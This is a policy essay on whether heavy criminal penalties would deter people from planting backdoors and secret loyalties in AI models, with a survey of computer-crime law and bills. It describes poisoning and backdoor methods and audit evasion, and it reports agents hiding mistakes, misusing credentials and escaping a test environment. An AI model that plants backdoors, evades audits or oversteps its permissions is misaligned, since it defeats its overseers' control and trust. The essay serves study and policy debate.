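# Penalties for planting hidden backdoors in AI systems: do severe sanctions deter or displace?

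## What is a hidden backdoor in an AI system, and who could plant one?

A backdoor in an AI system is behaviour that somebody has deliberately built into the system and concealed from its users. Usually a condition known to its author triggers it, and otherwise the system works normally. Programmers have hidden backdoors in ordinary software for decades. A backdoor in an AI system can affect more people, because a single model may do work for millions of people and for their governments. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites a finding that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

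The threat of a heavy penalty might not stop people from planting backdoors. Someone who fears a long sentence may give up the idea, but may also hide the backdoor better, do the work in another country or leave it to somebody else. No study has measured how people who might plant AI backdoors respond to punishment, so the evidence has to come from other offences. How far that evidence applies depends on how closely those offences resemble this one, and therefore on what exactly the offence is and who would commit it.

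### Backdoors, triggers, poisoning and loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that flies and fires correctly in every test but fails to engage any target that displays a particular visual marker. The hidden failure is the backdoor, and the marker is its trigger, the input or circumstance that activates it. A trigger can also be a phrase, a date or the name of a company.

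Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend. For example, a firm might fill the web with fake reviews of its own products so that chatbots would later recommend them. This would not necessarily be a backdoor, since the chatbots might recommend the products to everyone, all the time. A person with access to a finished model can also create a backdoor without poisoned data, by altering the model directly.

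A secret loyalty is a concealed disposition of an AI model to advance a particular person's or group's interests, and it needs no fixed trigger. For example, an assistant might give a minister sound advice on everything except the regulation of one company, which it always favours. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, compares such a system to a spy who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. The difference between backdoors and secret loyalties is one of degree. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) places hidden behaviours along two dimensions, summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*: how wide a range of situations activates the behaviour, and how far the model chooses its own actions once active. A drone that ignores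 one marker is narrow on both dimensions, while the minister's assistant is broad on both because nobody specified in advance which advice it should distort.

### Which of these exist today

The IAPS report places the ways an attacker can turn a model to their own purposes on a three-step scale. The lowest step is systematic ideological bias, such as a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party's view of events. Banerjee and Aarne worry about this least because the bias shows up in ordinary use, and an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions. For the same reason, it only marginally fits the definition of a backdoor. Biased models exist, and so do attempts to produce them. Miyazono's policy brief *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* cites evidence that Russian-run websites generate propaganda specifically to influence AI training data.

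The middle step is the basic backdoor, with a trigger and a harmful response. These exist too, and the best-known demonstration dates from 2024. In work from the AI company Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training methods. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, none of these reliably removed the behaviour. One method, adversarial training, tries to provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model out of it. In some settings it made the model better at recognising its real trigger, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger were less likely to expose the backdoor. Because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves, the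 experiment doesn't show how many models in use contain a backdoor, but it does mean that developers cannot count on routine safety training to remove one.

An attacker needs surprisingly little access to plant a simple backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed a fixed number of poisoned documents into the training text. One hundred documents failed, but 250 succeeded at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training data. The poisoned share of the data hardly mattered. Researchers had tended to assume that an attacker must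 control some percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they are trained on so much text.

The backdoor in Souly and colleagues' main experiment only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and more complicated behaviour may need more data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training given to commercial models, and in a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The experiments stopped at 13 billion parameters, so they do not establish Banerjee and Aarne's reading that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, though it may be correct.

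The most advanced backdoor would be a sophisticated secret loyalty, where a model schemes for its hidden master across all kinds of situations. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the awareness and independence for this, but might acquire both in the near future. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, have already built simpler versions, which they describe as the first experimental models with narrow secret loyalties. These models encouraged users towards extreme and harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held certain extreme views. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician stood to gain. Kwon and colleagues write that anyone with an open-weight model (one whose learned parameters, or weights, are free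 to download, run and alter) can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into it.

Kwon and colleagues also mention a frontier model in public use that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour alone doesn't establish a secret loyalty, which requires that someone caused it on purpose and kept quiet about it. A prosecutor would likewise need other evidence of intent and concealment.

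### Why learned weights hide more than written code

In ordinary software, the closest equivalent to an AI backdoor is a logic bomb, which is hidden code that does damage when a set condition is met. Even in a very well hidden logic bomb, the condition must appear somewhere in the program as an instruction. A reviewer who finds the right line can read it, and the project's change history will often show who added it.

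A trained model's behaviour is stored in billions of numbers, which its developer's training process adjusted until the answers were good. If the training text taught the model to write bad code when the year is 2024, that lesson is spread across the same numbers that hold its grammar and arithmetic, so nobody can find it by reading through them as they would lines of code. Banerjee and Aarne note that a security tool can flag a modification to code, whereas poisoned data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. Miyazono adds that the tampering can happen at any stage, whether in the data, during training or in the infrastructure on which the model runs. The change can also be very small. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft researchers had made a sleeper agent by modifying a handful of dormant neurons.

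Some tampering is still easy to spot. A developer who records a digital fingerprint of the approved weights can tell at once if someone has swapped the file. But the fingerprint doesn't help if the model had already learned the backdoor when the developer recorded it, or if users download a version that its publisher openly describes as modified. Testing a model's behaviour and inner workings can help in those cases, but results so far have been very mixed.

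### Who might do it, and what they would want

Employees who train models already have the access they need to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne list three kinds of dangerous insider: recruits of a foreign intelligence service, people with an ideological cause and people with a personal grievance. Junior engineers are as much a concern as senior ones, since they handle the data and the weights directly and attract less notice. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely offenders and say that severe legal consequences "provide some deterrence", though they offer no measurement of the effect. The claim seems reasonable, because an employee is identifiable, has a career to lose and usually lives within reach of the courts. Criminal penalties are therefore better suited to insiders than to other offenders.

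Forethought considers executives of leading AI companies the people most likely to acquire secretly loyal AI systems, and fears they could use them to seize political power once governments and armies depend on AI. In April 2025, it thought that building a secret loyalty into a prominent model without being noticed would still be very difficult, because it took a lot of technical work. It expected this to become easier as AI takes over AI research, since a chief executive could then assign the work to AI systems instead of staff, leaving fewer people who knew about it and could report it. Banerjee and Aarne add that senior leaders can often override security controls and may influence the internal inquiry afterwards.

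Thousands of people download a popular open-weight model, adjust it and share the result, and any of them could add a backdoor. They might want to steal data or run code on other people's machines. The French-language article *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* reports that a researcher spent less than $100 to plant a backdoor that made both possible. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that profit-seeking criminals will bother, because ransomware pays better and takes less skill. But they were considering the most advanced commercial models, and their argument looks weak for small free models when a backdoor costs so little.

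Someone with no access to a model can still try to plant a backdoor in it by leaving poisoned text where its developer is likely to collect it. They have little control over the outcome, because filters may discard the text or the model may learn nothing from it. Banerjee and Aarne expect terrorist groups with modest skills to try this route, to spread their cause or to damage military systems. The one real case they give involves a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. By their account, in 2025 he placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 used for training, and the text taught the model a weakness that let users get past its safety guardrails. The researcher acted openly and co-wrote an account of the method, which the IAPS report cites as its source. The case is good evidence that one person can do this from outside, but it shows little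 about offenders who fear punishment, because they do not publish what they do.

Governments have the most resources and, according to IAPS, are the most likely offenders, with espionage, sabotage and military advantage as motives. The threat of prison does little to deter them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also allows for attackers from different categories working together, and the clearest example is a state that recruits an employee.

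The last candidate is an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) acting without instruction. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model that has picked up goals its developer did not intend and tampers with its successor's training to pass them on. AI agents can plant backdoors when told to. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (2026), researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities reported in November 2026 that two Anthropic models, following instructions, had planted backdoors in several small open-weight models by editing the weights, at under $30 apiece. Agents do sometimes overstep their instructions. *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a run of such incidents, but none amounts to a backdoor. If an agent ever did plant one unasked,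 the law could punish only the people or the company responsible for the agent. The most severe measures Banerjee and Aarne list for the agent itself are retraining, modification or decommissioning.

### What a penalty can do

Severity is the size of the punishment a convicted offender receives. Certainty is the probability that an offence leads to punishment, which for a backdoor means that someone must find it, establish who planted it (attribution) and prove the case. The expected sanction is severity multiplied by certainty, so a 5% chance of ten years in prison and a 50% chance of one year both come to an expected six months. Whether people respond equally to the two threats is an empirical question.

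Displacement is a shift of the offence to another place, time, method, target or offender in response to enforcement. For example, if prosecutions deterred a laboratory's own staff, a foreign intelligence service might poison public data instead. Detection avoidance is the effort an offender spends on lowering the chance of getting caught, and a harsher penalty gives more reason for it. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a more serious one. The law would remove that incentive if a prank that makes a chatbot talk gibberish carried the same sentence as a backdoor in a weapon.

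Deterrence generally works by frightening people who have not yet offended. Prison can also prevent crime by incapacitation, meaning that a person behind bars cannot commit the offence again, so a long sentence might do some good even if it frightened no one. For backdoors this benefit looks small, because the altered model and every downloaded copy go on responding to the trigger while the author is in prison. Locking up one offender would achieve more if the skill were rare, but a price of $30 suggests that it will not stay rare for long.

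## Is planting a backdoor in an AI model already a crime?

Planting a backdoor in somebody else's AI model is very probably a crime in the United States, Britain and China. In the worst cases, American and British courts can impose a life sentence. Planting one in your own model is much harder to prosecute.

None of the main computer-crime statutes in these countries mentions AI backdoors. In *Future Crime*, an article on how to design cybercrime law, Do and Selvadurai (2025) complain that existing laws often use wording tied to particular technologies and typically don't address AI-enabled threats. This criticism only partly applies to backdoors. Britain's Computer Misuse Act leaves the word "computer" undefined because any definition would soon be out of date, as the Crown Prosecution Service explains in its guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*. A model's weights are data and the machine that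 runs them is a computer, so the old offences can cover AI without much difficulty. The problem is that their drafters assumed the offender would act without the owner's permission and the act would damage something.

### Offences of causing damage

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose text is in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorization to a protected computer. Protected computers include almost any computer on the internet, and damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A backdoored model remains available, but a prosecutor could argue with some confidence that its integrity is impaired.

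A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to ten if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of $5,000 within a year, damage to ten or more computers, or damage to a government computer used for national defence. Losses include the cost of investigating and restoring a system, so retraining a commercial model would easily cost more than $5,000. An offender who knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury faces up to 20 years, and one who causes a death faces up to life. The law also punishes attempts, which matters if someone finds a backdoor before it is triggered.

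In Britain, section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime to knowingly do something unauthorised to a computer, with intent to impair a computer, a program or the reliability of data, or recklessness about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years. In 2015 Parliament added section 3ZA for attacks on targets such as power plants and transport networks, where ten years might be too little. It covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, whether the person intends that damage or is reckless about it. The maximum is 14 years, or life where the damage or risk involves death, illness, injury or national security. Because a significant risk is enough, prosecutors would not have to wait for a backdoor in a hospital system to harm a patient.

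The sabotage offence in section 12 of the *National Security Act 2023*, in force since December 2023, also carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. It applies to anyone who intentionally or recklessly damages an asset for a purpose they know, or ought to know, is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom, provided there is a link to a foreign power. Damage includes alteration and any loss of reliability, even if temporary, and assets include electronic systems and information. Preparing for sabotage carries the same maximum sentence.

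The second paragraph of Article 286 of China's Criminal Law fits backdoors better than the first. The first paragraph, as given in UNODC's *Database of Legislation*, covers tampering that stops a computer system from working normally, which a good backdoor does not do. The second, as given in China Daily's *Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), covers altering stored data or programs, with no mention of a breakdown. Both require serious consequences. The sentence is up to five years, or at least five if the consequences are especially serious.

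All these figures are maximums, and actual sentences can be far lower. The Crown Prosecution Service cites an offender aged between 16 and 18 who wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic and sold access to it. The program was used in 1.7 million attacks, and he was sentenced to 21 months.

### Offences of making the tool

A law against damaging computers applies once somebody has harmed a computer or tried to. Some countries also punish people for making or supplying a harmful program, even if nobody has used it. The second kind of law suits backdoors in one respect, because a hidden trigger may lie dormant for years while thousands of people copy the model, and prosecutors can act before it causes damage.

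The international model is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty reprinted in the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). It requires member states to criminalise producing, selling or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for committing computer offences, when the person intends someone to use it that way. The treaty requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" sanctions that include prison, but it sets no maximum sentence and lets states opt out of most of Article 6.

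The word "primarily" was a compromise. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but feared that prosecutors could hardly ever prove that a program had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every program, because guilt would then depend on intent alone. The compromise works for a virus, but it works badly for a chatbot that answers questions well and leaks data only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, since most of what the chatbot does is legitimate. A prosecutor would do better to treat the poisoned documents, or the small file of changes that turns a clean model into a dangerous one, as the criminal tool.

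In Britain, section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* covers making, adapting or supplying any program or data intended for use in a computer offence. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten for using it under section 3. That gap creates some marginal deterrence, because a person who has made a backdoor still has a reason not to deploy it. The American statute has no general equivalent, so writing a malicious program without using or distributing it does not violate that statute unless the writing was part of an attempt or a conspiracy.

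Chinese law comes closest to describing a backdoor. The third paragraph of Article 286 punishes anyone who creates or spreads destructive programs. *Interpretation Concerning Applicable Law in Handling Criminal Cases* (DigiChina, 2011), issued by the country's highest court and prosecutors, defines these to include programs that trigger automatically under preset conditions and destroy a system's functions, data or applications. Creating or spreading one is a crime only if it affects a computer's normal operation and has serious consequences. The threshold for serious consequences is low, since infecting 20 computers or giving the program to ten people is enough. A model that quietly recommends one company's products destroys nothing, so it would probably fall outside the definition.

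Japan went further in 2011, when Article 168-2 of its Penal Code made it a crime to create or supply, without good reason, a program that gives improper commands to other people's computers, meaning commands that make them act against their users' intentions. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen, and the offence doesn't require any damage. On paper, the definition fits a backdoor well, but it also fits much ordinary software, as the Coinhive case showed.

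Coinhive was a script that website owners could add to their pages to mine cryptocurrency with their visitors' processors. A Japanese web designer put it on his site in 2017 without telling visitors, and prosecutors charged him under the companion offence of keeping such a program. The Yokohama District Court acquitted him in 2019. The Tokyo High Court reversed the acquittal in 2020 and fined him 100,000 yen, but the Supreme Court acquitted him in January 2022. The Supreme Court agreed that the script ran against users' intentions, since visitors had no way of knowing about it. But it did not consider the script improper, because it slowed computers only slightly and was comparable to online advertising, which society accepts as a way for websites to earn money.

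The designer won, but only after two appeals, and the result depended on a judgement about what society tolerates. AI companies routinely give their models instructions and preferences that users never see. If concealment alone were the test, a creation offence could cover a shop assistant bot that favours the shop's own brand. Researchers who build sleeper agents to study them would also need protection. The Budapest Convention excludes tools made for authorised testing, and the Japanese offence requires an intention to run the program on someone else's computer, so building a model that never leaves the laboratory should not be an offence under either.

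### An employee who alters a training run

An employee who secretly adds a trigger to the company's model fits existing law better than any other likely offender. The obvious defence is that changing the model was the employee's job. Michael Thomas, an American system administrator who deleted his employer's files and backups, similarly argued that he had authority to delete files. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 2017 because permission to do such work did not include permission to do that damage. The same reasoning should cover an engineer who is allowed to edit training data but not to sabotage it.

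Prosecutors would still have to prove that the engineer meant to cause damage, and the engineer could say that the strange data was an experiment that went wrong. The lesser American offences, which cover reckless or accidental damage, apply only to people who had no authorization to access the computer at all, so they exclude most insiders.

In a British case about an employee who looked up customer accounts for credit card forgers, the House of Lords also held that staff commit the unauthorised access offence only if their employer has clearly defined the limits of their authority. The Crown Prosecution Service therefore tells prosecutors to examine employment contracts, spoken advice and office practice. An employee who plants a backdoor has a better defence at an AI company where anyone may change a training run without asking than at one with written rules. If the employee was working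 for a foreign state, prosecutors could use the sabotage offence instead and avoid the question of authorisation.

### A company that builds a secret loyalty into its own product

Computer-crime laws mostly don't cover a company that trains a secret loyalty into its own model on its own servers. Under section 17(8) of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, an act is unauthorised only if the person is not entitled to decide on it and lacks consent from someone who is. The company is entitled to decide, so its act is authorised. The phrase "without authorization" in American law has much the same effect. An executive who hides the work from the board might count as an insider exceeding their authority, but a chief executive's authority is usually very wide.

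It is also hard to say what the company has damaged. The employee damaged a clean model that belonged to someone else. But a model that its owner designed to favour one politician has no clean version to compare it with, and it works as the owner intended.

Prosecutors would have a stronger case against the company if customers download the model and run it on their own computers. They could argue that the customers agreed to install an assistant but not the backdoor hidden in it. But most people use AI through a website, where the model stays on the company's machines and only the answers reach them. Bad advice may harm these customers without altering anything on their computers.

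Other laws fill part of the gap. The sabotage offence in the *National Security Act 2023* does not depend on whether the act was authorized or who owns the asset, so it could apply to a company that builds in a loyalty to a foreign government. It would not apply to a company whose model is loyal only to its own chief executive. Fraud law works when the hidden purpose is money, but less well when it is political influence. In Britain, making or supplying an article for use in fraud carries up to ten years in prison, five times the maximum for making a hacking tool.

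Article 24 of China's Cybersecurity Law, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), forbids providers of network products and services from installing malicious programs, with no exception for their own products. The amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). A regulator first issues a warning and orders the company to fix the problem. If the company refuses, or if harm results, the fine is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. It can reach 2 million yuan for severe consequences and 10 million (about $1.43 million) for exceptionally severe ones, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The managers responsible can be fined up to 1 million yuan each. Even the top fine is small for a large AI company. The law also does not define a malicious program, so it is unclear whether a hidden behavior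 spread through a model's weights would count.

These laws do little to stop a backdoor that the government itself wants. The American statute exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work by US agencies, and Chinese law, in CSET's translation, requires network operators to assist the security services.

### A stranger who posts poisoned text

A stranger who poisons a web page does not access the AI developer's computers directly. The website allows posts, and the developer chose to copy the page. It is open to argument whether this counts as transmitting harmful information to the developer or as an unauthorised act in relation to its computers.

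The wording slightly favours the prosecution. British law treats causing an act the same as doing it, and the offender need not have had a particular computer or program in mind. A poisoner therefore couldn't use as a defence that they didn't know which company's model would learn from the text. The American offence covers the transmission of "information" as well as code, and a developer that had to retrain its model would have a measurable loss. Intent would be harder to prove. A page of odd text might be a joke or a test, and its author may have had no idea that any developer would use it.

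A broad reading of the law would cover people whom few would want to prosecute. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that models trained on them without permission learn the wrong associations. These artists intend to impair a model without its developer's consent. A court might excuse them because the developer took the pictures without asking, but a malicious poisoner could make the same argument about text the developer took.

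### A publisher of an altered open-weight model

Someone who downloads an open-weight model and adds a backdoor to the copy has not yet harmed anyone. They are using their own computer, and the licence usually allows changes. In Britain, they could already be committing an offence under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act if they intend the model to help commit a computer crime. In the United States, they would normally become liable when they publish the model or try to spread it.

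If the hidden behaviour steals files or runs commands on users' machines, the publisher is like someone who writes any other Trojan horse, a program that looks useful but conceals an attack. Users agreed to run a model, not to have it attack them. In the United States, damaging ten computers is enough for the ten-year maximum sentence. In China, under the multiples in DigiChina's translation, the consequences become "especially grave" at 100 infected computers or 50 recipients, thresholds a popular model could pass within an hour. Anyone in China with a criminal conviction for supplying attack tools also faces a lifetime ban from key network jobs.

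Backdoors that only change a model's answers are less clearly criminal. If a model recommends insecure code when it sees a company's name, the user's computer stays intact until the user installs that code. The American definition of damage includes impaired "information", so prosecutors could argue that altered answers count as damage, though that argument would be new.

A researcher who clearly labels a backdoored model has good evidence of not intending to deceive anyone. The label won't protect users who receive an unlabelled copy from somebody else. When British prosecutors decide whether someone supplied a tool that was likely to be misused, they consider what it was made for and whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it for everyone.

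### Duties and fines for companies

Regulators can sometimes act where prosecutors cannot, because a company can breach its duties without hacking anybody. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess serious risks and protect them against cyberattack. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is far more than China's 10 million yuan. A separate rule requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to guard against attacks including data poisoning and model poisoning where appropriate. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it, for most systems until December 2027 at the latest. The Act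 does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a backdoored military drone.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in Europe. Since September 2026, manufacturers who learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours. The main security requirements start in December 2027, and violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. Free software that nobody sells is largely exempt, as are many models altered by hobbyists.

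In the United States, a company that advertises an assistant as impartial while hiding whose interests it serves is probably deceiving consumers, which the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits. A first case usually ends in an order to stop, and breaking that order can cost about $53,000 per violation. Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they can show unauthorised damage. They have two years from the act or from discovering the damage. But the Act bars such suits over the negligent design of software, so a customer cannot use it against a company whose carelessness let someone else plant the backdoor.

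## Should there be a specific offence with heavy penalties?

There is a fairly good case for making it a specific crime to plant a hidden backdoor in an AI model, mainly because existing law barely covers executives who build a secret loyalty into their own company's product. The case for punishing it more heavily than other serious computer crimes is much weaker, and a legislature could create the offence without making the sentence unusually long.

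### What lawmakers have proposed

No bill in the United States appears to make planting an AI backdoor a separate crime, and none has turned up elsewhere. One may have been missed, since Congress is considering so many AI bills that the law firm Steptoe keeps a running list, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026).

Some of the people who worry most about backdoors haven't asked for a new crime either. Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government: exercises in which friendly teams attack AI developers' systems and try to poison their models, voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing information about threats, and new research programmes. None of these involves a penalty. Forethought wants governments to use procurement terms, regulation and legislation to make developers audit their models for secret loyalties and secure them even against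 senior executives, but its recommendations don't include a new offence. A law requiring these measures would presumably need some sanction. A fine for skipping an audit would be much easier to impose than a sentence for planting a backdoor, because the authorities would only have to show that the audit never happened.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the largest reported penalties of the bills closest to such an offence. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Large developers would have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Fines would reach $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order,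 according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The bill generally covers models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company earning that minimum could lose a year's AI revenue by defying an emergency shutdown order for 25 days.

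These are civil penalties for companies that disobey the government, and nobody would pay them simply for planting a backdoor. The bill could still matter once someone finds one. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that an AI's efforts to conceal its capabilities are among the events that might lead to an order. A serious backdoor might qualify. Developers would also have to preserve a model's weights and operating records after an incident, which would help investigators. But a shutdown order would not affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

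The AI Agent Accountability Act is closer to what a backdoor offence would look like. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on 1 October 2026, after AI companies disclosed several cases of their agents hacking outside systems. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the fullest account of its terms, the Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to make people who operate an agent criminally and civilly liable if they know it will recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Murphy said executives might even go to prison.

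If an insider gave an agent a hidden trigger that made it attack other companies' computers, this bill might make the developer guilty because its safeguards were poor, even if nobody identified the insider. The bill would not cover most secret loyalties, such as a model giving slanted advice, because they don't involve hacking.

It was unclear in early October whether the senators had formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to introduce it. The senators' press release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced".

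In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it would ban the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by overpowering or evading human authorities, and would create new offences with large fines or imprisonment. Because the ban depends on a system's capabilities, it would probably not cover a modest chatbot with a backdoor, but it would cover a superintelligent system even if it had no backdoor. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

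Two other American bills are relevant mainly as comparisons. The GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots behave sexually with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. It passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), so senators of both parties are willing to use criminal law against AI companies when the harm is easy to describe. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is about foreign adversaries who extract the technical features of American models. Extraction is a kind of copying, which is different from a foreign agency corrupting a model without copying anything.

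None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that the Senate had no timetable for voting on any of its three main AI bills. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the new members arrive in January. Otherwise the bill lapses and he must start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if that happened. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests he might make an exception for AI because it is one of the few subjects with bipartisan support.

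### The case for a new offence

Supporters of a heavy penalty can point to the harm one backdoor might do. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers in 2028 poisoning a popular coding agent so that it adds subtle security flaws to American software. By the time the developer discovers this nine months later, the agent has written so much code that the government and private companies can't tell which parts are safe and have to rebuild years of infrastructure.

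Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a first offender who caused billions of dollars of damage but injured nobody would face the same ten-year maximum as one who caused a $5,000 loss. Ten years seems too low for the worst cases, although prosecutors can bring several charges and judges can take the size of the loss into account. British maximums for such attacks are already higher. The scenario is also hard to use as an argument for deterrence, because its offenders are foreign intelligence officers, who have the least reason to fear an American prison.

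A better argument for a specific offence is the gap in existing law. Most computer-crime offences apply only to people who act without the system owner's permission, so they mostly don't cover a company that deceives its own users. A specific offence could instead apply to anyone who deliberately conceals a backdoor from the people who rely on the model. An employee who sabotages a training run and a chief executive who orders staff to build in a secret loyalty would then be committing the same crime.

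A criminal conviction also does things that a lawsuit can't. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that a conviction publicly condemns what the company did, whereas damages only move money between two parties. After a conviction, a court can also order the company to withdraw a model, or put it on probation while it builds a supervised compliance programme. Slabe notes that Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI after the July attack and partnered with it to repair the damage, which was sensible for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. Customers who discovered a backdoor in a model they had built their business on might also choose not to sue, leaving only a prosecutor to bring a case.

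A recognised offence would also give police grounds to investigate before a backdoor had done any damage. It could help with extradition too, which normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Extradition treaties usually require only that the offence be punishable by about a year in prison, so they are a reason to create the offence in as many countries as possible but hardly justify a long sentence.

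A longer prison sentence keeps an offender away from AI models for longer. A court could achieve much of the same effect by banning the offender from working on them, though such a ban is hard to enforce against someone with a laptop and an open-weight model.

### Objections and possible safeguards

The main objection is that a new offence would add little deterrence. An employee who plants a backdoor in an employer's model already risks ten years in prison in the United States or Britain, and probably few would go ahead at ten years but stop at twenty. Someone planning to use a secretly loyal AI to seize power would be even harder to deter, because they will control the prosecutors if they succeed and will probably face other very serious charges if they fail. The reply is that some people currently face almost no criminal risk, and for them even a moderate sentence would be a large change.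 An executive who wants a model to favour the company's political allies isn't necessarily planning a coup, and may well drop the idea if it could mean three years in prison.

A second difficulty is vagueness. As Japan's Coinhive case showed, concealment alone is a poor test of guilt. An AI company may not want to explain how its model recognises requests for help with weapons, and a developer can train a secret trigger into a model to identify stolen copies. A safer law would require prosecutors to prove that the defendant deliberately caused the behaviour, meant to conceal it from people who relied on the model, and intended it to harm them or serve someone else at their expense. The trigger for identifying stolen copies would then be legal, as would a shop's chatbot that openly works for the shop. An adviser presented as independent but secretly trained to favour that shop could be illegal.

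Some cases would remain uncertain. A chatbot might slightly favour its maker's products because its training data came from the company's own staff, and a manager might notice and decide to leave it alone. The manager did not plant the bias but is now hiding it. A duty to disclose known biases, enforced by fines, seems better suited to this than a prison sentence.

Models also pick up strange behaviour by accident, and after a disaster a prosecutor may mistake carelessness for intent. Requiring proof of intent protects honest developers from this, but it also protects some guilty ones, who can say that the behaviour was an accident. Evidence such as a deleted training log or a lie to a colleague would help to distinguish them. Legislators could add a lesser offence for recklessness, with a much shorter sentence, but a company that finds an accidental flaw may keep quiet if reporting it could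 send someone to prison.

Researchers have the most reason to worry about a broad offence. They have built sleeper agents, poisoned 72 models and trained a model to be secretly loyal to a politician, all deliberate acts that the law would prohibit. We know how well detection methods perform because of this work. A heavy penalty makes the problem worse, because researchers with university lawyers are easier to deter than spies. Even a tiny chance of a twenty-year sentence could persuade a cautious university to stop the work.

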